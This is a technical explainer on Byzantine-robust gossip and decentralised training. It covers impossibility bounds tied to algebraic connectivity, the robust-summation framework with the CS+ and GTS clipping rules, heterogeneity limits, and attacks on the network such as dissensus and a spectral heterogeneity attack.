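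The last step is to find μ₂ for the honest subgraph, which consists of two cliques, with each device linked to k devices in the other clique. Suppose every device in one clique holds the value 1 and every device in the other holds −1. For a device holding 1, the differences from its neighbours sum to zero within its clique and to 2k across the k outside links. The Laplacian therefore multiplies these values by 2k, so 2k is an eigenvalue. Gaucher and colleagues check that no other nonzero eigenvalue is smaller, so μ₂ = 2k.

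Since b = k, the network has 2b = μ₂ for every choice of m and k. No guarantee stated in terms of b and μ₂ can therefore hold once 2b reaches μ₂. The same is true when 2b exceeds μ₂, because a guarantee for all networks with μ₂ at or above some value lower than 2b would also have to cover the three cliques.

If k = m, the network is a complete graph of 3m devices, m of which are Byzantine. The condition 2b < μ₂ then requires more than twice as many honest devices as Byzantine ones, which is the classical limit that fewer than one third of devices can be Byzantine.

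At the other extreme, when k = 1 and m = 1,000, each honest device has 1,000 honest neighbours and one Byzantine neighbour, yet no algorithm can give the guarantee. More honest neighbours do not help when nearly all of them are in the device's own clique, because they add no information about the other clique. A limit on the number of Byzantine neighbours per device allows this network, although a third of all its devices are again Byzantine and a limit on the total would exclude it.

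### Why four rules stalled

The two groups of ten on which the four rules stalled are the honest part of this network with m = 10 and k = 1. They stall even without the third clique. Suppose every device in one group holds 0 and the other group reports 1. If the other group is Byzantine, each honest device has only one Byzantine neighbour, which the rules allow for, so an error-reducing rule must leave the first group at 0. The first group receives the same messages if the other group is honest, so the rule must leave it at 0 then as well. Any rule that protects against one arbitrary neighbour per device in this way must therefore stall on this network. ClippedGossip with the oracle threshold avoids stalling only because each device is told that its partner is honest.

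The older condition for W-MSR gives almost the same limit. In the three-clique network, a device has 2k neighbours outside its own clique, so the network is at most 2k-robust. With F = k, W-MSR needs a (2k + 1)-robust network, which is one more than the network can provide. Gaucher and colleagues think it would be interesting to connect the two measures in general, but do not try to.

### What the three cliques leave open

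A particular network beyond this limit can still be defensible. Suppose a single Byzantine device, linked to all twenty honest ones, replaces the Byzantine clique in the three-clique network with m = 10 and k = 1. Each honest device still has one Byzantine neighbour and the honest subgraph is unchanged, so b = 1 and μ₂ = 2 as before. Removing five of the ten links between the honest cliques lowers μ₂ to 1 or less, so 2b is at least twice μ₂.

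Suppose, however, that every device knows the layout of this network and also knows that at most one device is Byzantine. Any two devices without a direct link can then send each message along three routes that share no intermediate device, and accept the version that arrives by at least two of them. That version is always the true one, because at most one route passes through the Byzantine device. The 21 devices can therefore behave as if they were all linked to each other. On a complete network, the guarantee for Gaucher and colleagues' practical rule holds up to a Byzantine share of one fifth, well above the one in 21 here.

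The defence works because it uses the total number of Byzantine devices and the network's layout, which b and μ₂ don't specify. It also needs far more communication than gossip. Gaucher and colleagues note a similar mismatch in decentralised optimisation without attackers, where the best algorithms' guarantees depend on the spectral gap, while the proven limits depend on the network's diameter, the largest number of steps needed to get from any device to any other.

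### One attacker at a bottleneck

A single Byzantine device is harmless in that example because honest messages have several ways around it. He et al. prove that a single Byzantine device at a bottleneck can defeat every algorithm. The network in their Theorem II has two honest cliques, A and B, with n devices each and a single link between them. One Byzantine device has a link to each clique. All devices in A hold 0.

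- If B also holds 0, the true mean is 0. The Byzantine device pretends to be the entrance to another clique just like B, in which everyone holds 1.
- If B holds 1, the true mean is 0.5. The Byzantine device now pretends to be the entrance to a clique in which everyone holds 0.

Either way, clique A appears to have links to two cliques, one holding 0 and the other 1, and its devices cannot tell which is real. The correct value is 0 in one case and 0.5 in the other, so whatever number they settle on is wrong by at least 0.25 in at least one case. This error does not shrink as the cliques grow, even though the Byzantine device's share of the links does. With a hundred devices in each clique, it has two of the network's 9,903 links, about 0.02 per cent.

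The network also violates the other conditions. The bottleneck makes μ₂ at most 2/n, far below 2b = 2. Removing one or two devices splits the network, whereas Fischer and colleagues require a connectivity of three to tolerate a single Byzantine device. The theorem adds clear proof that a tiny share of devices and links can be enough to defeat any rule. The outcome depends on where the attackers are, since ClippedGossip worked despite a similar bottleneck when they were elsewhere.

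Theorem II leaves open how much Byzantine weight a given bottleneck allows. He et al. argue that δ/γ², the ratio of Byzantine weight to squared spectral gap in their guarantee, captures the problem's difficulty. The three-clique example suggests that this is too pessimistic. With m = 18, k = 1 and Metropolis-Hastings weights of 1/20, δ is 0.05 and γ is 0.1, so the impossibility starts at δ = γ/2. For the same γ, the guarantee for ClippedGossip requires δ to be below 0.0025, even if the constant c in its theorem is only 2. Most of this twentyfold gap comes from the analysis, because CS+, a later clipping rule, has a guarantee that holds up to half the limit.

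### The limit set by the data

All these limits apply even to averaging, where honest devices differ only in their starting values. In training, their loss functions can also differ in steepness, which lowers the tolerable share of Byzantine devices even with a trusted server.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that the usual constant bound on heterogeneity, ζ², fails even for fitting a line. Suppose the model is a single number θ, one device has the loss θ²/2, and another has a loss that does not depend on θ. Their gradients are θ and 0, so the mean squared distance from their average, θ/2, is θ²/4, which has no upper limit.

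Allouah and colleagues therefore allow the differences to grow with the average gradient. Their condition, called (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity, requires that at every model

mean squared distance from the average gradient ≤ G² + B² · (length of the average gradient)².

G covers the differences between gradients that remain at the best model, where the average gradient is zero. B measures how fast these differences grow as the average gradient gets longer. In the example, the squared length of the average gradient is also θ²/4, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1. Setting B = 0 gives the usual assumption, with G in place of ζ. For plain averaging, B is always zero because the gradients differ by the same amount everywhere.

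If G is above zero, no algorithm can guarantee any finite error once the share of Byzantine devices reaches

1/(2 + B²).

The proof divides n devices into three groups. The first f devices have steep losses with their minimum at a distant point z, and the last f have equally steep losses with their minimum at 0. The other n − 2f devices have almost flat losses, also with a minimum at 0. Either steep group could be Byzantine, following the protocol with an invented loss. If the group at 0 is Byzantine, the best model for the honest devices is close to z, because the flat losses have little effect. If the group at z is Byzantine, the best model is 0. The server receives the same gradients in both cases, so its model must be far from the best in at least one case.

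B determines how flat the losses in the middle may be. Suppose they are completely flat, and the losses of the honest steep devices have their minimum at 0. These devices make up a share p = f/(n − f) of the honest ones. They all have the same gradient g, and the other honest devices have a gradient of zero. The average gradient is pg, and the mean squared distance from it is p(1 − p)‖g‖². Dividing this by the squared length of the average gradient gives (1 − p)/p = (n − 2f)/f. The condition allows such losses if B² ≥ (n − 2f)/f, or equivalently f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²).

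Above this share, the proof can make the middle losses arbitrarily flat while moving z further away. Allouah and colleagues let the squared distance to z grow in proportion to K, where 1/K is the curvature of the flat losses. The squared length of the flat devices' gradients at z then shrinks as 1/K, so the gradient differences at z stay within G² while the error grows without limit. Below this share, the flat losses must keep some curvature, which limits how far apart the two best models can be.

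In a network of twelve devices, raising B from 1 to 2 halves the limit. With B = 1, the construction works with three groups of four, since (12 − 8)/4 = 1. The limit is one third, and at most three devices can be Byzantine. With B = 2, it works with two steep devices on each side and eight flat ones, since (12 − 4)/2 = 4. The limit is then one sixth, and the network can tolerate only one Byzantine device.

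Some error is unavoidable even below the limit. For strongly convex losses, every algorithm has a worst-case excess loss of at least

(G²/8μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f),

where μ is a lower bound on the curvature of the honest devices' average loss. With twelve devices and B = 1, the last factor is 1/9 for one Byzantine device, 1/3 for two and 1 for three. With B = 0, it would only rise from 1/10 to 1/2. Allouah and colleagues show that gradient descent with an ideal aggregation rule would match both the limit and the order of this error. Known rules can match the order of the error, but their guarantees stop at a smaller Byzantine share.

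It is hard to say how large B is in practice. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues prove that the condition holds with B² = 2L/μ − 1, where L is the greatest curvature of any honest device's loss. If L is ten times μ, then B² = 19 and the limit is one in 21. But the formula can greatly overestimate B. For example, it gives B = 1 for devices with identical bowl-shaped losses, where the true value is zero.

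Allouah and colleagues also trained a linear classifier of handwritten digits on ten honest devices, each with images of only one digit. They added between one and nine Byzantine devices, which reversed the sign of their gradients. They tested four aggregation rules, including the trimmed mean and the geometric median, after first averaging each gradient with its nearest neighbours. All four rules failed to converge once more than a quarter of the devices were Byzantine, well below one half. If B² were 2, the theoretical limit would be exactly one quarter. Allouah and colleagues see their theorem as the first formal justification for such early failures. The evidence is weaker than that suggests, because the rules may have failed at lower limits of their own.

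The theorem assumes a server, but its argument also works for gossip. The devices with flat losses are honest in both cases, and the Byzantine devices follow the protocol but use an invented loss, as in the argument by Sundaram and Gharesifard. On any network, the devices with flat losses receive the same messages in both cases and end up with the same models. The limit therefore also applies to gossip, as long as both cases satisfy the algorithm's assumptions about the Byzantine weight and the honest subgraph. On a fully connected network without signatures, the stricter of the two limits applies, which is one third for B up to 1 and 1/(2 + B²) for larger B. The training guarantees for ClippedGossip, MoNNA and CS+ assume that B is zero.

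## CS+ and the robust gossip framework

No rule can be guaranteed to reduce the error on every network once 2b reaches μ₂, the algebraic connectivity of the honest subgraph. Gaucher and colleagues' framework shows how close a given rule comes to this limit using a number ρ, which measures how far Byzantine neighbours can mislead a single device in one round. A rule with constant ρ reduces the error on every network where 2ρb < μ₂, so the ideal value of ρ is 1. Their own rule, CS+, is a form of clipping with ρ = 2.

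### Adding up differences instead of averaging models

In plain gossip, a device adds up the weighted differences between its own model and its neighbours' models, and moves against the sum. The framework keeps this update but replaces the sum with a robust version F:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) − η F(wᵢⱼ, xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t) for all neighbours j).

BRIDGE instead applies its robust rule to the models, which biases the mean on a sparse network. When nodes sum the differences between their models, the contributions at the two ends of each link cancel out, as in plain gossip. A robust sum breaks this cancellation only to the extent that it differs from the true sum over the honest neighbours, so the analysis only has to bound that error.

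### Robust summation

Let zⱼ be the difference between a device's own model and neighbour j's, and let S be the set of its honest neighbours. F is a (b, ρ)-robust summation if

‖F − Σ_{j∈S} wⱼzⱼ‖² ≤ ρb Σ_{j∈S} wⱼ‖zⱼ‖²

for all vectors and weights, and for every set S that leaves out neighbours with a total weight of at most b. The left side is the squared error compared with a device that knows which neighbours are honest. The right side contains only honest differences, so attackers cannot raise it.

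If b is zero, F has to equal the plain sum. If all the honest neighbours hold the same model as the device, the right side is zero and the device must not change its model. A fixed clipping threshold does not meet this second condition.

Analyses of training with a server use a similar but stricter condition, with the variance of the honest vectors on the right-hand side instead of their squared lengths. The trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum all satisfy the stricter condition, so they are also robust summations for some ρ. The looser condition allows rules with better constants.

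A small example shows why ρ cannot be below 1. Suppose neighbours with a total weight of b report a difference of 1, and others with the same total weight report 0. If the first group is Byzantine, the right side of the condition is zero, so F must be 0. If the second group is Byzantine, the correct sum is b, but F is still 0 because the device has received the same messages. The squared error is then b². The condition allows at most ρb², so ρ must be at least 1.

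### Why the error falls

The proof compares a round of robust gossip with a round of plain gossip among the honest devices alone. Let V be the total squared distance of the honest models from their mean, and let Q be the sum of wᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over all links between honest devices. Then Q is at least μ₂V.

Each eigenvector of the honest subgraph's Laplacian describes a pattern of disagreement, such as one half of the network holding higher values than the other. Take a pattern with eigenvalue μ, and let y be the part of the honest models that follows it. Plain gossip shrinks y to (1 − ημ)y. The devices' summation errors add ηe, where e is the part of those errors that follows the same pattern. The result is

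(1 − ημ) · y + ημ · (e/μ),

which is a weighted average of y and e/μ if η is at most one over the largest eigenvalue, μmax. The square of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the squares, so the new squared length is at most (1 − ημ)‖y‖² + η‖e‖²/μ. The errors can also shift all models together, and that shift obeys the same kind of bound. Adding everything up, the total squared distance from the old mean is at most

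V − ηQ + ηE/μ₂,

where E is the sum of the devices' squared errors.

The definition of robust summation limits E to 2ρbQ. The factor of 2 arises because each honest link counts once at each end. The new total is therefore at most V − η(1 − 2ρb/μ₂)Q, and since Q ≥ μ₂V, it is at most

(1 − η(μ₂ − 2ρb)) V.

The error falls whenever 2ρb is below μ₂. By the same argument, the squared distance the honest mean moves is at most 2ρbη times the devices' mean squared distance from it.

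On a complete graph, μ₂ is the number of honest devices, and the condition becomes a Byzantine share below 1/(2ρ + 1). The slides *Adversarially Robust Distributed Optimization* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) give this formula. With ρ = 1, the limit is the classical one third.

### Drift over many rounds

A single round always brings the honest devices closer to their original mean, but several rounds may not. In the second round, the theorem measures progress towards their new mean, which the attackers shifted in the first round. The devices disagree less after every round, but these shifts in the mean add up.

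The size of the drift depends on two ratios. Let φ = 2ρb/μ₂ be the share of the permitted Byzantine weight that is in use, and let κ = μ₂/μmax be the eigenvalue ratio. (Gaucher and colleagues write δ and γ.) With η = 1/μmax, the mean squared disagreement shrinks at least by the factor 1 − κ(1 − φ) in each round, so the devices reach agreement. Their final squared distance from the original mean is at most

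4φ / (κ(1 − φ)²)

times the mean squared distance at the start. If this factor is above 1, the devices may agree on a value that is worse, on average, than the ones they started with.

In a network of two groups of 13 honest devices, each device has links to every other device in its own group and to eight in the other group. Here μ₂ is 16 and κ is about 0.64. If the attackers use a quarter of the permitted weight, one round removes at least 48 per cent of the error, and the factor for the final error is about 2.8. At three quarters, one round still removes at least 16 per cent, but the factor rises to about 75.

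These figures are too pessimistic, because the bound lets attackers slow down agreement and move the mean with full force at the same time. The theorem for one round limits the two effects together. Any squared distance by which the attackers move the mean comes off the disagreement that they can exploit later. Taking this into account brings the factor down to

1/(κ(1 − φ)) − 1,

which is about 1.1 in the first case and 5.2 in the second. On a complete graph, where κ is 1, this guarantees a net gain after full agreement whenever φ is below one half.

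A smaller step size η reduces the drift in each round but slows agreement in the same proportion, so it doesn't improve the bound on the final drift.

### Discarding or clipping the longest differences

The geometric trimmed sum (GTS) discards the longest differences, up to a total weight of b, and adds up the rest. If discarding the last difference in full would bring the total above b, GTS discards only part of its weight. On a complete graph with equal weights, GTS is nearest-neighbour averaging.

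For every Byzantine difference the device keeps, it has discarded honest ones of at least the same weight and length. The error is therefore at most twice the total length of the discarded honest differences. Since their weight is at most b, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives ρ = 4. No smaller constant is possible, because if only one honest neighbour differs from the device, by A, and an attacker reports a difference slightly shorter than −A, the device discards A and keeps the attacker's difference, so its error approaches 2A.

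CS+ is the computable clipping rule from *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, extended to links with different weights. It lowers the clipping threshold τ until differences with a total weight of 2b are at least as long as τ. With unit weights, the threshold is the length of the 2b-th longest difference, and CS+ returns

Σⱼ wⱼ Clip(zⱼ, τ).

The earlier proof required 4bμmax ≤ μ₂², but the new analysis requires only 4b < μ₂. On an honest ring of ten, this raises the largest permitted b tenfold, to 0.095, which is still too small to allow even one Byzantine neighbour. In 2025, Youssef Allouah and colleagues used the same clipping threshold for training with a server, where the server clips the gradients before applying another robust rule.

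As in the earlier proof, honest differences with a total weight of at least b reach the threshold τ. Clipping shortens each of these by its length minus τ. The attackers add at most bτ, which the subtracted thresholds cancel, so the total error is at most the combined length of these honest differences. Their total weight is at most 2b, which gives ρ = 2.

### One device under attack

Suppose a device has five neighbours with unit weights, one of them Byzantine, and sets b = 1. The model is a single number, and the differences with the four honest neighbours are 1, 1.2, −0.8 and 0.5. These sum to 1.9, so the device should move down. The Byzantine neighbour chooses its message so that the fifth difference is −1.1.

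GTS discards the longest difference, which is the honest 1.2, and returns −0.4, so the device moves up, away from where its honest neighbours would take it. CS+ sets its threshold to 1.1, the second-largest length. It shortens 1.2 to 1.1, leaves the other differences unchanged and returns 0.7, so the device moves in the right direction, though too slowly.

The table shows what happens when the attacker sends other negative differences.

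| Attacker's difference | GTS returns | Error | CS+ returns | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| −1.1 | −0.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| −1.19 | −0.49 | 2.39 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| −100 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The error of GTS approaches 2.4, twice the longest honest difference, but drops to zero once the attacker's difference exceeds that length. The error of CS+ never exceeds 1.2. GTS is therefore perfect against a crude attack and poor against one just inside the cut-off, while CS+ has a moderate error in both cases, so a test with crude attacks would favour GTS.

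### A single Byzantine neighbour

The limit of 1.2 in this example reflects a general result. With unit weights, the 2b-th longest difference sets the threshold, so clipping does not shorten it. A closer count then bounds the error of CS+ by the combined length of 2b − 1 honest differences. This lowers ρ from 2 to 2 − 1/b, and the guarantee holds as long as 4b − 2 < μ₂.

For b = 1, the condition is μ₂ > 2, which is the limit for every algorithm. A torus of nine honest devices has μ₂ = 3, so CS+ can protect it when each device has one Byzantine neighbour. The general condition, 4b < μ₂, would exclude this case. The advantage over the general condition disappears as b grows. If 2b − 1 honest neighbours differ from the device by A and all other neighbours, including the attackers, report no difference, the threshold is zero and the device loses all the information from those 2b − 1 neighbours.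 The error is then (2b − 1)A, so ρ cannot be lower than 2 − 1/b.

### Thresholds that require knowing who is honest

If a device knew which neighbours were honest, it could choose a better threshold for any b. With unit weights, the optimal oracle threshold of Gaucher and colleagues is the length of the b-th longest honest difference. The honest differences that reach the threshold then have a total weight of exactly b, rather than up to 2b, and the proof for CS+ gives ρ = 1. Clipping could therefore reach the limit with this threshold, but a real device cannot compute it without knowing which neighbours are honest.

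ClippedGossip's oracle threshold is √(S/b) in this notation, where S is the weighted sum of the squared honest differences. Gaucher and colleagues prove ρ = 4 for it, so its theoretical guarantee is weaker than that of CS+, even though it uses information that CS+ doesn't need.

| Rule | Treatment of long differences | Needs to know who is honest | Proven ρ | Guarantee | Limit on a complete graph |
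|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTS | Discards a weight of b | No | 4 | 8b < μ₂ | 1/9 |
| CS+ | Clips a weight of 2b | No | 2 | 4b < μ₂ | 1/5 |
| ClippedGossip's oracle | Clips at √(S/b) | Yes | 4 | 8b < μ₂ | 1/9 |
| Optimal oracle | Clips an honest weight of b | Yes | 1 | 2b < μ₂ | 1/3 |

Part of ClippedGossip's poor constant comes from its proof, which uses a²/τ to bound a − τ, the loss from clipping a difference of length a at threshold τ. The tighter bound a²/(4τ) also holds, because a²/(4τ) − (a − τ) = (a − 2τ)²/(4τ) ≥ 0. With this bound, ρ is at most 25/16 for ClippedGossip's threshold and at most 1 for half that threshold. However, no device can compute either threshold exactly, and Gaucher and colleagues find it unclear how far the guarantee would hold with an approximate threshold.

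Partial knowledge can be enough in special cases. In the three-clique network from the impossibility proof, each honest device knows that its Byzantine neighbours all belong to one of the other two cliques. Its links to those cliques have a total weight of 2b, of which exactly b is Byzantine. Gaucher and colleagues point out that clipping these links also achieves ρ = 1.

### From "optimal" to "near-optimal"

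The first version of the paper, *Achieving Optimal Breakdown for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024), made a stronger claim. It proposed a rule called CG+, which clips at the (b + 1)-th longest difference instead of the 2b-th. It stated that CG+ is error-reducing whenever 2(b + 1) < μ₂, and called the rule optimal because this condition is close to the limit of 2b < μ₂. The final version replaces CG+ with CS+, doubles the leading term in the condition from 2b to 4b and calls the result near-optimal.

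For b = 1, the two rules are identical. For larger b, the proof for CG+ has a sign error, and the stated guarantee is false. Suppose 41 honest devices and ten Byzantine ones are all linked. One honest device holds 1 and the other 40 hold 0, so the honest mean is 1/41. Since 2(b + 1) is 22 and μ₂ is 41, the theorem implies that the error falls by almost half in one round.

The Byzantine devices send 1 to every honest device at 0. Each device at 0 then sees eleven differences of length 1, ten of them from Byzantine devices. The eleventh-longest difference sets the threshold, so CG+ clips nothing, and with η = 1/41 the device moves to 11/41. The Byzantine devices send 2 to the honest device at 1, which also moves to 11/41. All the honest devices now agree, but their mean squared distance from 1/41 is 2.5 times its initial value.

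Under CS+, the threshold is the length of the 20th-longest difference. This is zero for the devices at 0, so only the device at 1 moves, and the same attack leaves less than a tenth of the original error. CG+ clips too few differences because one honest device with an unusual model is enough to raise the threshold for all b attackers. Under CS+, at least b honest differences are as long as the threshold or longer.

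### The guarantee for training

During training, each device takes its usual momentum step and then runs one round of robust gossip. The single-round theorem has the form of an (α, λ)-reduction, with α = 1 − κ(1 − φ) and λ = κφ. Gaucher and colleagues can therefore reuse MoNNA's training proof, with the same assumptions on the losses and the same constants L, σ and ζ.

If φ is below 1, the squared length of the gradient of the honest devices' average loss, averaged over T rounds, is of order

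Lσ / (κ(1 − φ)√T) + ζ² / (κ²(1 − φ)²).

This holds at every honest device's own model, and the disagreement between the models shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Only the first term vanishes with longer training. On a network with κ = 0.1 and half of the permitted Byzantine weight in use, the second term is 400ζ².

The lasting term also has a weakness that ClippedGossip's theorem avoids. It does not disappear when there are no attackers, although plain decentralised training has no such error. Gaucher and colleagues reduce it by letting the devices communicate several times between gradient steps. After about 1/(κ(1 − φ)) exchanges, times a logarithmic factor, the lasting error is of order

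φζ² / (κ(1 − φ)²).

This does vanish without attackers. In the example it is 20ζ² instead of 400ζ², but each gradient step now takes about 20 exchanges, times the logarithmic factor. ClippedGossip's theorem needs only one exchange per gradient step for this, but it holds only for a much smaller Byzantine weight.

### Late messages

As in MoNNA, a device cannot wait for every message, because Byzantine neighbours may stay silent. Gaucher and colleagues let it proceed once the missing messages have a total weight of at most b. The missing messages may all be from honest neighbours, while every Byzantine message arrives on time.

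The device now has two errors, F's error on the messages that arrived and the omission from the sum of the honest differences that did not arrive. The squared length of the missing part is at most b times the weighted sum of its squared differences. Gaucher and colleagues conclude that ρ at most doubles, and mention a tighter bound of ρ + √ρ. Applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to the two errors together gives an even tighter bound of ρ + 1.

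For CS+, this raises the constant from 2 to 3, and the limit on a complete graph falls from one fifth to one seventh. For GTS, the limit falls from one ninth to one eleventh, the same share as in MoNNA's main theorem, but without a broadcast protocol. The framework still assumes that communication happens in rounds, so a message may be late within a round, but devices cannot run at entirely different speeds.

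### Choosing b, the weights and the step size

Both GTS and CS+ require a value for b, the number of Byzantine neighbours each device should be able to withstand. The actual number can be unknown, and the guarantee holds as long as it is no larger than b. However, whoever chooses b cannot check that it is large enough.

Setting b too low can make CS+ fail completely. If the device in the example keeps b = 1 but has two Byzantine neighbours, both can report a difference of −100. The second-longest difference sets the threshold, so CS+ clips nothing and returns −198.1. For larger b, CS+ withstands more Byzantine neighbours than GTS before breaking down completely. Its threshold cannot exceed the longest honest difference until there are 2b Byzantine neighbours, whereas GTS lets an arbitrarily large value through as soon as there are b + 1. With b = 3, GTS breaks down completely at four Byzantine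 neighbours and CS+ at six. Neither has a guarantee for the numbers in between.

Setting b too high wastes information from honest neighbours. A device with ten neighbours and b = 3 limits its six longest differences to the length of the sixth, even when nobody is attacking. The condition 4b < μ₂ also becomes harder to meet. Since μ₂ can be at most slightly larger than the smallest number of honest neighbours that any honest device has, the condition requires roughly four honest neighbours for every Byzantine one.

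The value of b must also cover the worst-placed honest device, so one device with too many Byzantine neighbours can void the guarantee for the whole network. Gaucher and colleagues suggest, as future work, counting such devices as Byzantine. The remaining honest devices might then satisfy the condition. However, reclassifying a device removes its links from the honest subgraph and adds to the Byzantine weight around its neighbours, which can make the condition harder to satisfy.

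The step size η depends on the weights. With unit weights, η must be at most 1/μmax, which depends on the whole honest subgraph. The devices can replace μmax with the largest eigenvalue of the full network, because removing the Byzantine devices never raises that eigenvalue. With Metropolis-Hastings weights, the largest eigenvalue is at most 2, so η = 1/2 is always safe, and each device needs only its neighbours' link counts. The guarantee for CS+ then holds if the spectral gap of the honest subgraph is more than four times the Byzantine weight. ClippedGossip's condition involves the square of the gap.

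CS+ adds little computation. A device measures the length of each difference once and finds the threshold among those lengths, so computation grows in proportion to the number of neighbours and parameters, as it does in plain averaging.

### The remaining factor of two

Gaucher and colleagues leave open whether a practical rule can achieve ρ = 1 in general. CS+ achieves it for a single Byzantine neighbour with unit weights, but its ρ stays close to 2 for large b. A later paper, *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026), uses robust summation for training with a server. The server simulates one round of robust gossip among the vectors it receives, as if their senders formed a complete graph, and then applies a second robust rule to the results. This extends the framework's use but does not improve its constant.

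*Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026) uses a statistical test to identify the Byzantine devices and removes them from the network. The remaining devices then train together and, with high probability, converge to a stationary point with no lasting error, as fast as the best comparable methods without attackers, up to a constant factor. This result depends on the network staying well connected after the removals. A stricter setting of the test makes that more likely because it removes fewer honest devices by mistake.

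When the honest devices' data differ, no robust sum can guarantee exact convergence, which requires a stronger assumption. A Byzantine device can follow the protocol using an invented loss, so a test can identify it only with prior knowledge of how honest data vary.

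## Attacks that exploit the shape of the network

The guarantee for CS+ holds against every attack, but only on well-connected networks. On poorly connected networks such as a ring or a dumbbell, the evidence comes from experiments, which can only test known attacks. Most of the attacks in the experiments described so far come from training with a server and do not exploit the network's shape, but two newer ones do. An attacker must also decide which devices to take over.

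### Two attacks from training with a server

In the attack from A Little Is Enough (Gilad Baruch and colleagues, 2019), Byzantine devices shift each parameter of the honest mean by z standard deviations, which keeps their values within the natural spread of the honest ones. They choose z so that they and the honest devices even further out just form a majority. With 20 honest and five Byzantine devices, a majority is 13, so eight honest values must lie beyond the false one. If honest values follow a normal distribution, 40 per cent of them are more than about 0.25 standard deviations above the mean, so z is about 0.25. The median of all 25 values is then the attackers' value.

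Rules that compare whole models by distance do no better. Suppose a typical honest model is at distance s from the mean and its parameters vary independently. Two honest models are then about 1.4s apart, while the false model is only about 1.03s from each of them, so an honest device using such a rule would trust the false model more than most of the honest ones.

Fall of Empires, by Cong Xie and colleagues (2019), describes the attack that the earlier experiments call inner product manipulation. The attackers send the average honest gradient multiplied by −ε. They aim to give the combined gradient a negative inner product with the true one, so that a descent step raises the loss. With 20 honest and five Byzantine devices, plain averaging returns (20 − 5ε)/25 times the honest average, which changes sign at ε = 4. A robust rule would probably reject a vector that long, but it may accept a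 short one. Late in training, the average gradient is small compared with the batch noise, so a short vector in the wrong direction looks like an ordinary noisy gradient.

### A separate message for each victim

Both attacks assume that all devices send their messages to the same place. He et al. list three reasons why Fall of Empires needs changing for a network: the Byzantine devices may have different honest neighbours, devices exchange models instead of gradients, and each device averages only over its own neighbourhood.

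False values near the honest mean of the whole network can also be easy to detect. Suppose one clique holds values around 5, another holds values around −5, and a single link joins them. The overall mean is about 0, but no honest device holds a value near 0. A false value near 0 would be an obvious outlier to a device whose other neighbours all hold about 5, and a trimming rule would remove it.

Gaucher and colleagues therefore start from the victim's own model. A Byzantine neighbour of device i sends

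xᵢ + ζᵢaᵢ,

where aᵢ is the direction of the attack and ζᵢ its size. If ζᵢ is small, the message is close to the victim's model, wherever that is. For A Little Is Enough, aᵢ contains the standard deviation of each parameter over the honest models, and for Fall of Empires it is the reversed honest mean. The same form also covers attacks designed for networks, which differ only in aᵢ.

### Dissensus

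He and colleagues designed the dissensus attack to keep honest devices from agreeing. The attackers work out where a victim's honest neighbours would move it, and push it the other way. If the weights are equal and the victim has one Byzantine neighbour, that neighbour sends

xᵢ − ε Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢ),

where the sum is over the honest neighbours. With ε = 1, the push exactly cancels the honest pull under plain averaging, so the victim stays where it is. With a larger ε, it moves away from its neighbours.

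In the example with honest devices at 1, 2, 3 and 4, an attacker with ε = 1 sends them −5, 0, 5 and 10, and no device moves. With ε = 1.5, the devices move to 0.4, 1.8, 3.2 and 4.6, and their distances from the mean grow by 40 per cent each round. The mean stays at 2.5 because the pushes on the four devices add up to zero. A server that averaged these messages would get the right answer, so He and colleagues call the attack uniquely decentralised. They also state that plain gossip on a fully connected network recovers the correct consensus under dissensus, but the example shows that this is true only of the mean, since the devices never reach agreement.

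The earlier zero-sum attack by Jie Peng and Qing Ling (2020) makes the models a device receives add up to zero. The attacker usually has to send messages far from the device's own model, which makes them easier to detect.

In the dumbbell experiment, ClippedGossip lost accuracy as the Byzantine weight rose under a dissensus attack with ε = 1.5 and up to three Byzantine devices. He and colleagues explain that the average of all honest models became worse than each clique's own average because the two cliques were in effect disconnected and had settled on different solutions. An attacker can therefore degrade the shared model just by keeping the groups apart.

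### From one round to many

Gaucher and colleagues derive dissensus from a single aim, which also leads to a stronger attack. They describe a round as plain gossip among the honest devices plus a disturbance:

X(t+1) = X(t) − ηWX(t) + ηE,

where row i of E is the attackers' push on device i. They measure disagreement by the weighted sum of squared differences over all honest links. For a small step size η, the disturbance adds about 2η⟨WX, E⟩ to this sum, where the brackets mean that matching entries are multiplied and added up. If the total length of the pushes is fixed, the increase is greatest when E points in the same direction as WX. Row i of WX is Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ), which points away from device i's honest neighbours. The best attack for a single round is therefore dissensus.

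Later rounds of gossip undo part of this increase. If the attackers instead want to maximise disagreement after s further rounds, the term to maximise is

2η⟨W(I − ηW)²ˢ⁺¹X, E⟩.

This expression multiplies a pattern of disagreement with eigenvalue μ by μ(1 − ημ)²ˢ⁺¹. As s grows, the patterns with large eigenvalues fade and the one with eigenvalue μ₂ dominates. Its eigenvector e, the Fiedler vector, has positive entries on one side of the network's weakest cut and negative entries on the other. The entries are largest in magnitude for the devices farthest from the cut. Gaucher and colleagues' spectral heterogeneity attack sets aᵢ to row i of eeᵀX, which pushes each side further in the direction in which it already differs from the other.

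A small network shows how the two attacks differ. Devices A1, A2 and A3 are all linked to each other, as are B1, B2 and B3, and one link joins A3 to B1. All weights are 1, which gives μ₂ ≈ 0.44. Each A device holds the value 1 and each B device holds −1.

| Device | Value | Fiedler vector | Dissensus direction | Spectral direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | 1 | 0.46 | 0 | 1.11 |
| A3 | 1 | 0.26 | 2 | 0.62 |
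| B1 | −1 | −0.26 | −2 | −0.62 |
| B2, B3 | −1 | −0.46 | 0 | −1.11 |

Dissensus pushes only the two devices at the link, because the other four already agree with all their neighbours. For the same total length of push and a small η, it at first raises disagreement 2.7 times as fast as the spectral attack. But most of the disagreement it creates is between a device and its own clique, and gossip soon smooths that out. With η = 0.1, ten further rounds of plain gossip leave 64 per cent of a spectral push but only 24 per cent of a dissensus push.

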